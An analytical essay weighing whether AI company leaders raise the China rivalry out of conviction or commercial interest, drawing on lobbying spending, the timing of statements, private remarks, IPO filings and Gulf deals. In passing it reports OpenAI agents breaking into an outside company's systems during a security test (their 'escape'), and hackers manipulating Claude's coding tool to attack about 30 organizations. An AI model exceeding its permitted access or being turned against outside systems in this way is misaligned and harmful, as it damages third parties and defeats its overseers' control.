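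That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections). Fortune (2025) reported that the group had $100 million in backing and would support friendly candidates of both parties in state and national races. Transformer reported that the group said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

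The super PAC and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, and by April 2026 they had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PAC itself raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) linked the donations to the industry's effort to fend off state rules. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks the spending, puts Brockman's contribution at $25 million and lists another $65 million in two Meta committees that it describes as dormant.

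Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival of the super PAC Leading the Future (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). By late June 2026, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups such as Leading the Future (Fortune, 2026). After 35 elections, Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return. Leading the Future had by then backed candidates in nearly 30 races (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). In July it still had $31 million for the general election campaign (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

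The donors presumably expected to gain more than they gave, so these sums are a rough minimum for what lighter regulation is worth to them. The sums are a poor measure of how much the donors care about China, because an investor who wanted fewer state laws for purely commercial reasons would have given the same amount. Much of the money came from investors and from Brockman personally, so it is weaker evidence about Altman or about OpenAI as a company. By comparison, Anthropic also warns about China but paid to help candidates who favor regulation.

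Of the three possible gains, capital is the largest measurable one. Regulation could matter as much, since one adverse copyright ruling or testing law could affect a lab's whole business, but its value depends on what courts and legislatures would otherwise do. Defense contracts matter much less to the frontier labs than either. The Pentagon money that some critics point to is the easiest motive to document, but probably the least important.

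### What a benefit proves

The companies' best reply is that a policy can make them money and still be right. OpenAI, for example, would profit from new transmission lines, but Lehane wrote that a line can take ten years or more to complete, and if that is true, it is a problem for the country regardless of who points it out. Google called a potential lack of new energy the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure, and Anthropic also asked for faster approvals. Their agreement adds little evidence because all three companies want the electricity, but anyone can check how long a line takes to build.

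A company that benefits from the argument has a reason to make it whether or not its leaders believe it, so the benefit alone doesn't show whether they are sincere. Adding up the benefits doesn't help much. A $40 billion tax credit is a stronger motive to lie than a $200 million contract, but an executive who sincerely thinks America needs more data centers would ask for the same credit.

The fit between each request and the reason given for it is more revealing. Anthropic's request to stop H20 sales fits well, because if the danger is Chinese companies training and running powerful models, withholding chips addresses it directly. (Anthropic also doesn't sell chips, so the ban would cost it little.) OpenAI's copyright request fits badly, because China's disregard for copyright is no reason why American companies shouldn't pay. Its preemption request falls in between, since a single national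 rule could well help American companies compete, but a voluntary one mainly helps those that would rather not comply. The loose fit suggests that OpenAI would have wanted both measures anyway, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because lobbyists often attach the strongest available argument to every item on a list.

The policies still have to be judged on their merits. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that giving up safety rules to beat China would fail even as a security policy. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained by dropping the rules would soon disappear, while the dangers would remain. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, also thinks the idea survives because it suits companies and politicians. Lehane used the shrinking gap to argue for lighter rules, writing that America's lead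 "is not wide and is narrowing". Which of them is right depends on how much the rules would slow American labs and how much harm they would prevent, and Lehane's submission contains no estimate of either.

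## Did the argument appear when it became useful?

The timing test compares the dates of each leader's statements about China with what else was happening at the time.

Statements from late January 2025 are almost useless for this comparison. As Transformer notes, DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day that Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Anyone who changed position in the next few weeks had both fresh evidence about China and a reason to please the new administration. Statements from well before or well after that day are more informative.

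| Date | Leader | Public position | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Zuckerberg | Jogs through Tiananmen Square | Facebook wants to enter China |
| April 2018 | Zuckerberg | Warns senators about Chinese competitors | Cambridge Analytica scandal |
| June 2023 | Altman | Asks China to help make AI safe | World tour on AI rules |
| July 2023 | Amodei | Asks senators to protect America's lead in chips | Chip controls are nine months old |
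| July 2024 | Altman | Sees "no third option" besides democratic or authoritarian AI | OpenAI needs capital; California debates SB 1047 |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Proposes a coalition of democracies with military superiority | Palantir deal follows within weeks |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Defends chip controls | DeepSeek R1; new president; Anthropic is raising money |
| February 2025 | Google | Drops its weapons pledge | DeepSeek R1; new president; rivals have defense deals |
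| January 2026 | Amodei | Opposes chip sales to China | White House has just allowed some |
| September 2026 | Altman | Wants a US-China safety pact | Rogue OpenAI agents; strong Chinese model; Xi's visit |

### Altman, from Beijing to "no third option"

Altman's position changed more visibly than anyone else's. In May 2023 he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which didn't mention China. They suggested that governments might fold the leading AI projects into one, or that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the most capable systems and restrict their use.

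Less than three weeks later, Altman told a Beijing conference by video that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher" and that China should play a key role in shaping safety rules, according to Caixin's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). Zheng's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* reports his practical reason, that China had some of the best AI researchers and that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, needed the best minds from around the world.

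OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so Altman wasn't trying to win customers there. But calling for cooperation also suited him, because he was touring the world to promote AI governance. TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* reports that he had recently charmed US senators and clashed with European regulators. He gave up nothing by making the speech, so it is no better evidence of what he believed than his later warnings are. He had reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project as early as 2017.

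In July 2024 Altman published his "no third option" column, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, in the *Washington Post*. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, lists the four things he asked for: security measures to protect the democratic coalition's lead, many more data centers and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy" policy covering export controls and foreign investment, and new ways of setting global norms. One of his examples for the last request was ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses and has no inspectors. The column also promised that public-private partnerships would "equip U.S. firms with the computing power" to spread AI's benefits. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that Washington should let the industry regulate itself.

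Altman's column cited two pieces of evidence about foreign intentions, both from 2017. They were Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. He could already have cited both in Beijing. DeepSeek's breakthrough came six months after the column.

OpenAI's circumstances had changed more. It needed far more computing power, and in October it closed a $6.6 billion funding round. California legislators were debating SB 1047. A column about defending democracy also gave the company a welcome change of subject after a spring in which Scarlett Johansson accused it of imitating her voice and Elon Musk said it had abandoned its mission for profit.

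The shift may have an innocent explanation, since Chinese models did improve in the first half of 2024 and an executive planning data centers will naturally think more about which countries will host them. Altman could also have wanted both Chinese help with alignment and an American lead. But "no third option" rules out the kind of joint project he had floated fourteen months earlier, and he didn't explain what had changed his mind. At a guess, the shift is perhaps twice as likely if his message followed OpenAI's needs as it is if his message followed the evidence about China, which is only weak evidence that it followed OpenAI's needs.

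Soon after Trump won the 2024 election, Altman said it was "critically important" for the US to lead in AI "with democratic values" (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman stresses need for Trump and US to lead*). When Fox News asked him about competition with China on December 1, he said that America and its allies needed to lead and that Trump would be "very good" at providing the infrastructure (Philstar, 2024). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that he was giving $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration fund (Fortune, 2024). In January, the week Trump announced Stargate, Altman wrote that watching the president more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

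Convenience is the obvious explanation for the praise, but he had already published the same claim about China in July, when Biden was president and nobody knew who would win the election.

### Altman's return to cooperation

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed at the frontier. That month OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into an outside company's systems during a security test. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes both as shocks to the debate in Washington. Chinese progress was now plain to everyone, which gave any leader who used China opportunistically a better opportunity than ever to do so.

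Altman talked about slowing down instead. He told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition from lab employees that asked Washington to develop international tools for deliberately slowing AI. In early September he predicted that from then on the companies would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" (Allen 2026, *Axios interview*). A week later, in another interview, he proposed a pact between Washington and Beijing (Ma 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). He acknowledged that each country feared the other would get superintelligence first, but said neither should take "loss-of-control risk in the race to beat the other country". His one-page agreement would set rules for development, testing and monitoring. The two countries, or an international body, would check that nobody broke the rules or used them to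 get far ahead.

On November 30 he and Brockman called on all the labs to accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. The idea is similar to the yearly cap on capability growth that they had suggested in May 2023. Over those three and a half years, the stark language of 2024 and 2025 looks like the exception.

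The simplest explanation for the return is that OpenAI's own agents had frightened Altman. He described their escape as the company's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But OpenAI also had a new interest in common rules. It had paused work on its most capable models, and it argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared standards. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like a Trojan horse, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported. Altman had in a way answered this the night before, when he wrote that the companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start.

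He was only partly out of step with the White House. That weekend Trump was still saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and on Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But Trump and Xi had agreed in May to restart official talks on AI, and Xi was due in America on September 24. The talks had stalled, as *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) explains, but the chief executive was not really defying Trump when he told him that a deal would win him the Nobel Peace Prize.

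Altman hasn't given up on American leadership either. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reported the company's proposal the same week Altman addressed the UN Security Council. OpenAI's November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, still treats the most capable systems as vital to national security. Altman has kept the theme of rivalry but now puts much more weight on cooperation than he did in 2024.

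So the 2026 record counts against the simple accusation that Altman brings up China whenever doing so would benefit OpenAI. It is still consistent with a broader accusation, that in 2023, 2024 and 2026 he stressed whichever part of his view suited OpenAI's situation. The broader accusation is harder to refute because OpenAI's situation and the evidence about AI both kept changing.

### Amodei before and after DeepSeek

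Amodei's position has moved much less. In July 2023 he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and his first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers. He wanted the US to maintain its lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. He also asked for a testing regime for new models and for public money to improve the tests.

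Anthropic was then two years old, and no Chinese lab was taking its customers. Amodei supported a protected American lead at least a year and a half before Chinese models became a serious commercial threat to his company, which is good evidence that he didn't invent the position to fend them off. It is weaker evidence of conviction in general, because he was endorsing existing policy, which took no courage. Biden had imposed the main chip controls in October 2022. The danger Amodei dwelt on most in 2023 was biological weapons, which anyone might build, not just China.

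Amodei went much further in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from the RAND think tank. A group of democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could then accept liberal democracy in exchange for a share of AI's benefits, or face a superior military. The essay came out three months before DeepSeek's R1, so R1 can't explain the harder line. Its timing still looks more convenient than that of Amodei's other statements, because within weeks Anthropic announced that it would supply its models to American defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. We would expect such a deal from a founder who already thought democracies needed AI-equipped armies, but a company preparing the deal would also have wanted that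 argument in print.

His January 2025 essay on DeepSeek was also commercially useful. Investors had just panicked that cheap models made the American labs' spending pointless, and Anthropic was raising a round that it closed in March at $3.5 billion. An essay explaining that the best models would still cost billions was useful to the company. But according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, he took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the chip controls were working, not as a reason to loosen them. He had made the same recommendation in 2024, so DeepSeek explains the essay's timing and urgency but little of its content.

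A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again argued against selling chips to China and named the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest worry among governments that might use AI for repression. By then the administration had changed, and in December 2025 Trump had decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Amodei kept making the China argument after it stopped matching the government's chip policy. If he had been tailoring his message to Washington, he would have had reason to soften it then, as other executives did.

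The Next Web notes that Anthropic benefits when being cautious and hard to copy protects a company from competition. That benefit has grown since 2023 as Chinese labs have caught up, so Amodei's position on chips is now worth more money to him than when he first took it. Because he took it before it was worth as much, the timing still suggests conviction. But he called for a crackdown on distillation later, when Chinese labs were already competitors.

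### Zuckerberg's reversal

Zuckerberg spent the mid-2010s trying to get Facebook into China, where the government had blocked it since 2009. He learned Mandarin, used it to answer questions at a Beijing university in 2014, and jogged through Tiananmen Square in 2016.

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese internet companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat". If America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to Transformer. His notes, captured by an Associated Press photographer, show that if a senator raised breaking up Facebook, he was ready to say that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

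Between the jog and the hearing, Beijing published its 2017 plan for AI leadership, and Chinese apps began to win users abroad. Zuckerberg may well have believed that Chinese companies were dangerous competitors, because for Facebook they were. But he was using the point to argue against rules and a breakup that threatened his company that week. He was also still courting Beijing. In July 2018, three months after the hearing, Facebook got approval to open a subsidiary in Hangzhou, China, but the authorities withdrew the approval almost at once. He didn't give a major speech contrasting American free expression with Chinese censorship until 2019, after Facebook's efforts to enter China had failed. In that speech, he said Facebook had never been able to agree with China on terms for operating there.

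Commercial interest explains this sequence better than a change of heart does. The case is much clearer than Altman's, but it mostly concerns social media, years before Meta was a frontier lab.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On February 4, 2025, it removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They referred to a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on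 AI that protects people and supports national security.

Almost everything that could have prompted the change happened in the preceding three months. DeepSeek had released R1 and Trump had taken office two weeks earlier. Meta had opened its Llama models to the American military in November, and Anthropic had made its deal with Palantir. OpenAI had announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, in December. On the day Google dropped the pledge, its parent company told investors it would spend about $75 billion that year, largely on data centers. Google had its own Pentagon award by the summer.

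The dates can't separate these causes, so it is more useful to ask whether the reason fits the act. China's plan to lead the world in AI was already public when Google made the pledge in 2018, and the company had opened an AI research center in Beijing only months before. Hassabis and Manyika could fairly answer that the technology had changed enormously since then, and that a rule written for a research specialty suited a general-purpose tool badly. A belief that democracies need strong militaries is also a real reason to drop a ban on weapons. It is a poor reason to drop the promise about surveillance, since abusive surveillance is a large part of what people fear from authoritarian AI. (The new principles do commit Google to human rights and international law, in more general terms.)

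Google hardly mentioned China in its submission to the White House in March. If fear of Chinese AI had driven its decision in February, it would be odd for Google to say so little about it a month later. More probably, Google wanted to compete for defense work on the same terms as its rivals and cited democratic leadership because it was the most respectable reason available.

### Where dates stop helping

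Two periods are the most informative because the news from China and the companies' own needs did not both give them a reason to warn. Altman took a harder line in mid-2024, when OpenAI had pressing needs and there was little new to report about China. In mid-2023, Amodei already wanted to protect the American lead, although Anthropic had little to gain from warning about Chinese competition. These facts justify treating the two men differently, but neither would settle the question for someone who already holds a firm view.

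Timing can't show whether someone calculated a message or came to believe it because it was useful. Altman may have talked himself into the harder line in 2024 while working out how to pay for data centers, and believed every word of the column.

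## Do leaders say the same thing in private and to investors?

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about whether Altman can be trusted. Their most damaging finding on China concerns what he told American intelligence officials in 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit looking for money.

### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

Altman reportedly told the officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state program on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he answered "I've heard things", according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof, but never supplied it. Intelligence officials investigated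 and found no evidence of such a project. One of them told the *New Yorker* that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Neither Kanchwala nor Transformer reports a response from Altman or OpenAI on this point, though OpenAI disputed another part of the article.

Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* goes further and reports that the official concluded Altman had made it all up. The quotation doesn't establish that, because people can base a sales pitch on a rumor they believe. The official was also judging Altman's motive, which is harder to check than whether the Chinese project existed.

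Even so, the episode counts against Altman more than most of what his critics cite. Intelligence officials were best able to follow up a lead about a secret Chinese program, and anyone who really feared one would have wanted them to. Altman could have told them who his source was, or at least what he had heard. The officials' failure to find anything is also fairly good evidence that the program didn't exist, since a project that size would need buildings, chips and thousands of staff.

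However, inventing a Chinese program would have been reckless, because Altman was speaking to the people best able to check. Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI that July, so stories of a secret effort would have been easy to believe. Altman most likely heard a rumor, half believed it, and stated it as fact because it helped him ask for money, though this is a guess.

Altman may not have been candid in these private meetings, because he was talking to a possible funder. Farrell and Gibbons warned about this situation, in which a speaker has more reason to exaggerate to one listener alone than to everyone at once. Kanchwala reports that Altman often compared AGI to the Manhattan Project but drew different lessons for different listeners. He spoke of urgency and national competition to officials, and of the dangers and the need for careful, internationally coordinated development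 to people worried about safety.

A person can sincerely hold both views, and most speakers adjust their emphasis to their audience. But a secret Chinese crash program would have mattered to the safety-minded listeners too. Anyone who believed it existed would have had to explain to them how international coordination could work with a country already racing in secret.

### The countries plan

OpenAI disputed the part of the article about a fundraising idea from its early years, which staff called the "countries plan". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, presented ways to avoid a global arms race in AI. Brockman reportedly proposed instead that OpenAI could make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war.

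Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared it to a prisoner's dilemma in which every country has to pay OpenAI. PC Gamer quotes him as saying it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that funding OpenAI costs a country 2, and that a country that funds it alone gains an advantage worth 10 while its rival loses 10. If the rival pays, a country ends up at −2 if it pays and −10 if it refuses. If the rival doesn't pay, the country ends up at +8 if it pays and 0 if it refuses. Both countries therefore pay, so OpenAI collects 4 and each country ends up at −2, instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had paid.

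OpenAI called this account of the discussions "ridiculous" and said that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks that might encourage countries to cooperate. According to PC Gamer, Farrow and Marantz reviewed documents from the time and reported that the plan was real, that executives liked it, and that they dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. A junior researcher remembered thinking in a meeting that the idea was insane. According to Futurism, Hedley told the reporters that the risk of losing staff "always" mattered more to Altman than the objection that a plan might start a war between great powers. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discussed the plan as a national security concern, along with Altman's ties to the Gulf.

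Several of these witnesses have reasons to dislike OpenAI. Clark left to co-found Anthropic, its closest competitor, and Hedley has since campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring as a more conventional company. The documents matter more than their recollections because they date from the time and presumably show whether executives treated the idea as a plan or a passing thought. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't deny that people discussed an arrangement among nations. The disagreement is about how serious the discussions were and whether they were meant to profit from rivalry or reduce it.

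If Brockman and Altman had thought then that a Chinese lead in AI would be a disaster, a plan with China as a paying customer should have appalled them. OpenAI's gentler version makes more sense for a nonprofit that had promised to benefit all of humanity, which might well want every major power involved. But if that version is accurate, the 2017 claim looks odder, because Altman would have been warning officials of a Chinese crash program while his colleagues worked out how to include China.

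This is still better evidence about Brockman than about Altman, and it concerns a plan that OpenAI dropped. It is also weak evidence of what either man believes now, because nobody in those years had seen a Chinese model that could compete with OpenAI's, and people may change their minds about selling to a country once it becomes a competitor.

### Emails and hearing notes

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public some of its founders' emails to each other, which suggest that the rival they worried about was usually American. In May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether they should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", more than two years before the phrase was used in the intelligence meetings. He reasoned that somebody would build the technology anyway and that it would be better if Google didn't build it first. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear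 of an "AGI dictatorship". Musk was worried about Demis Hassabis becoming the dictator, and Brockman and Sutskever were worried about Musk as well.

China does come up in July 2017, days after Beijing published its plan. Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper report about it and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed completely and sketched a path for OpenAI, from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then, at some unknown date, to a government project.

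This exchange is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders were sincere, because they worried about China when no official was listening. But they worried that China would steal OpenAI's work, which is a different threat from a Chinese program so advanced that OpenAI needed billions to match it. The conversation also moved straight from China to how OpenAI should restructure, so even in private they linked the threat to the company's need for money.

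Supran and Oreskes had 187 documents from ExxonMobil, while the public has only a handful of OpenAI emails on this subject. Both sides in the lawsuit also published the emails that helped their case. But the dispute is about whether OpenAI betrayed its nonprofit mission, so neither side had much reason to choose emails for what they revealed about China, and on that question they are probably less slanted than a leak from one of Altman's critics would be. The nearest equivalent from Anthropic is a memo Amodei sent his staff in 2025 about taking Gulf money.

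A photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes at his 2018 Senate hearing, including a line that breaking up Facebook would help Chinese companies. The line was for use in public, so it can't show whether he privately believed something else. He brought the argument to the hearing as one of a set of answers to expected attacks. A chief executive who sincerely feared Chinese competition might have prepared the same line, but he might also have raised the subject as a problem of its own.

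### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, the main part of a document called an S-1. Investors can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement or omits something important. Politicians and journalists can also read it, so a company risks being caught if it tells investors that it is far ahead of China but tells senators that its lead is slim.

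The prospectus has a section on risks to the business, which securities law requires and which also shields companies from later lawsuits, as Reuters reporter Echo Wang (2026) explains. Lawyers therefore list almost anything that could go wrong, so a listed risk isn't a forecast. Anthropic's list runs to 94 pages, according to Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026).

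Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article, summarized what Anthropic told investors about China. The table compares this with the company's public position.

| Subject | To Washington and the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | They keep powerful AI out of Beijing's hands | They have affected chip supply and could change the price of computing power |
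| AI regulation | Governments should require safety tests | Strict Western rules could help competitors in less regulated regions |
| Distillation | It lets Chinese labs partly escape the chip controls | It lets competitors offer cheaper products, and it raises security concerns |
| Chinese customers | Chinese law can force them to help intelligence services | Restrictions on serving them could shrink the market |
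| 2025 hacking campaign | A Chinese state-backed group misused Claude | The same |

The last row is the best evidence of consistency. Anthropic says it determined with "high confidence" in September 2025 that Chinese state-supported hackers had manipulated its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations, succeeding in a few cases. It had told the public the same thing in November 2025. Because the claim concerns a past event, a court could judge it false, which would be much harder with a prediction about the balance of power. Zhou points out that the attribution rests on Anthropic's word alone. Still, the company repeated it to potential shareholders, even though lying to them would be expensive and the misuse of its own tool is awkward to disclose.

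The regulation row looks more like a contradiction. Anthropic warns investors that tighter rules in the West may let less regulated competitors innovate and grow faster, which is close to Sacks's argument against safety tests. But a company can support a rule while recognizing its drawbacks. Amodei had already said in public that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down, so he was not hiding that drawback from Washington. The filing also warns that the company's stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

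The two accounts differ in emphasis on distillation. Amodei asks for a crackdown mainly on security grounds. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that copying could erode what sets its models apart and help others undercut it, and that copies might lack its safety controls. The commercial points belong there because a prospectus has to describe harm to the business. They show that Anthropic knows how much it would gain from a crackdown, but not that it wants one for that reason.

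Anthropic's public statement on Chinese customers, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), referred to "adversarial nations like China" and argued that companies under authoritarian control find it hard to resist demands for data or for help with spying. In the prospectus, the company discusses the same subject in terms of compliance costs and lost sales. Again the two are compatible, because the company can believe that a class of customers is dangerous and still have to tell shareholders what it loses by not serving them.

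### The missing danger

The strongest form of the China argument, Amodei's main fear that an authoritarian government gains lasting military superiority through AI, barely figures in the filing, at least as Zhou summarizes it. Zhou groups the China passages under five other themes: regulation and geopolitics, access to customers, data rules, chip supply, and cyberattacks. A war or blockade around Taiwan appears as a threat to the chip supply.

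It is only half convincing to answer that this would be a catastrophe for everybody and not a business risk in particular, because Anthropic did warn investors about a catastrophe of that size. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told them its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

A better explanation for the prospectus's silence about Chinese dominance is that Anthropic toned everything down. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the labs, read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. He thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Few people think Anthropic's founders are faking their concern about dangerous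 AI, since most of the founders left OpenAI partly because of it. If the prospectus understates even that concern, its silence about Chinese dominance is weak evidence that Amodei doesn't believe in the threat.

Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The filing treats this as necessary for Anthropic to survive against other companies, most of which are American, while Amodei's essays describe it as the reason a temporary American lead over China might last. Both could be true, but someone who read only the essays would underestimate how much of the race is between American companies.

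Newsquawk's *Anthropic tries to shore up investor confidence ahead of its blockbuster IPO*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes investors pressing the company about cheaper Chinese models before the filing. Their questions gave Anthropic a reason to discuss Chinese competition frankly, but also an incentive to tell investors that those models were far behind while telling officials that they were close. Its statements about distillation suggest that it didn't do this, since it concedes that copying could let competitors catch up at lower cost.

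Amodei also has less to fear from unhappy shareholders than most chief executives. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share that gives a company run by its founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. He still needs people to buy the stock, but they can't easily make him change his views on China afterward.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

Musk's AI company, xAI, went public as part of SpaceX, which had acquired it in February 2026. SpaceX's filing is an example of the normal gap between a company's pitch and its prospectus. Wang found that SpaceX was far more cautious in the filing than Musk was in public about data centers in space and settlements on Mars, and that it conceded both depended on unproven technology.

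The prospectus does use China to support the company's plans. It compares growth in electricity generation, which was under 3% a year in the United States between 2023 and 2025 and about twice that in China. SpaceX proposes to put computing in orbit, where it can run on solar power, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date for the first such satellites. Lehane had used the same gap in October 2025 to ask for tax credits and loan guarantees. The gap is real, and each company proposed to close it by building something it already wanted to build.

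OpenAI would be the most useful comparison, but it filed its prospectus confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. It will have to publish the document before it sells shares, which Parekh expects it to do next year. If OpenAI's leaders believe Lehane's warning that losing on copyright would end the AI race, they will have to tell investors that losing is a grave risk to the business. The prospectus will also test Altman's claim that OpenAI's best unreleased model is far stronger than anything in China, because shareholders, unlike senators, could sue over it.

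## Do deals with Gulf monarchies contradict the case for democratic AI?

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to help build a huge data center in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic took money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund that September, and from an Abu Dhabi state fund the following February. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are monarchies, so the deals test how consistently the companies apply their principle that democracies must lead in AI.

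### Sheikh Tahnoon's companies

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, is central to much of the Emirati side of these deals. He chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and MGX, the investment firm that G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala launched in 2024, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported that MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets.

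The UAE bans political parties and has no free press. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* cites the US State Department's human rights report for 2024, which found credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the pursuit of critics abroad. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, gives the country 18 points out of 100. Speech that causes "damage to national unity" is punishable by life imprisonment or death.

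In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok. A year later Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the app to Tahnoon through G42, one of his companies. An engineer who had worked at G42 told *Wired* that AI searched all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government found suspicious. G42 declined to comment to *The Intercept*. If these accounts are right, G42 has already taken part in the kind of surveillance that Altman and Amodei warn about when they discuss China.

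G42 also used to have close links with Chinese companies. It held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and had Huawei chips in its data centers. After secret negotiations with Biden's Commerce Department, it agreed to sell its Chinese holdings and remove the chips, which opened the way for Microsoft's $1.5 billion deal in April 2024, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). The break was only partial, because the ByteDance shares went to Lunate, another of Tahnoon's firms, and the UAE kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

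### Stargate UAE

OpenAI (2025) announced its overseas program, OpenAI for Countries, on May 7, 2025. It offered governments local data centers, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a joint fund for startups. In return, the governments would invest in Stargate. OpenAI said it wanted to spread "democratic AI", which it defined as protecting people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, supporting free competition, and including "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control".

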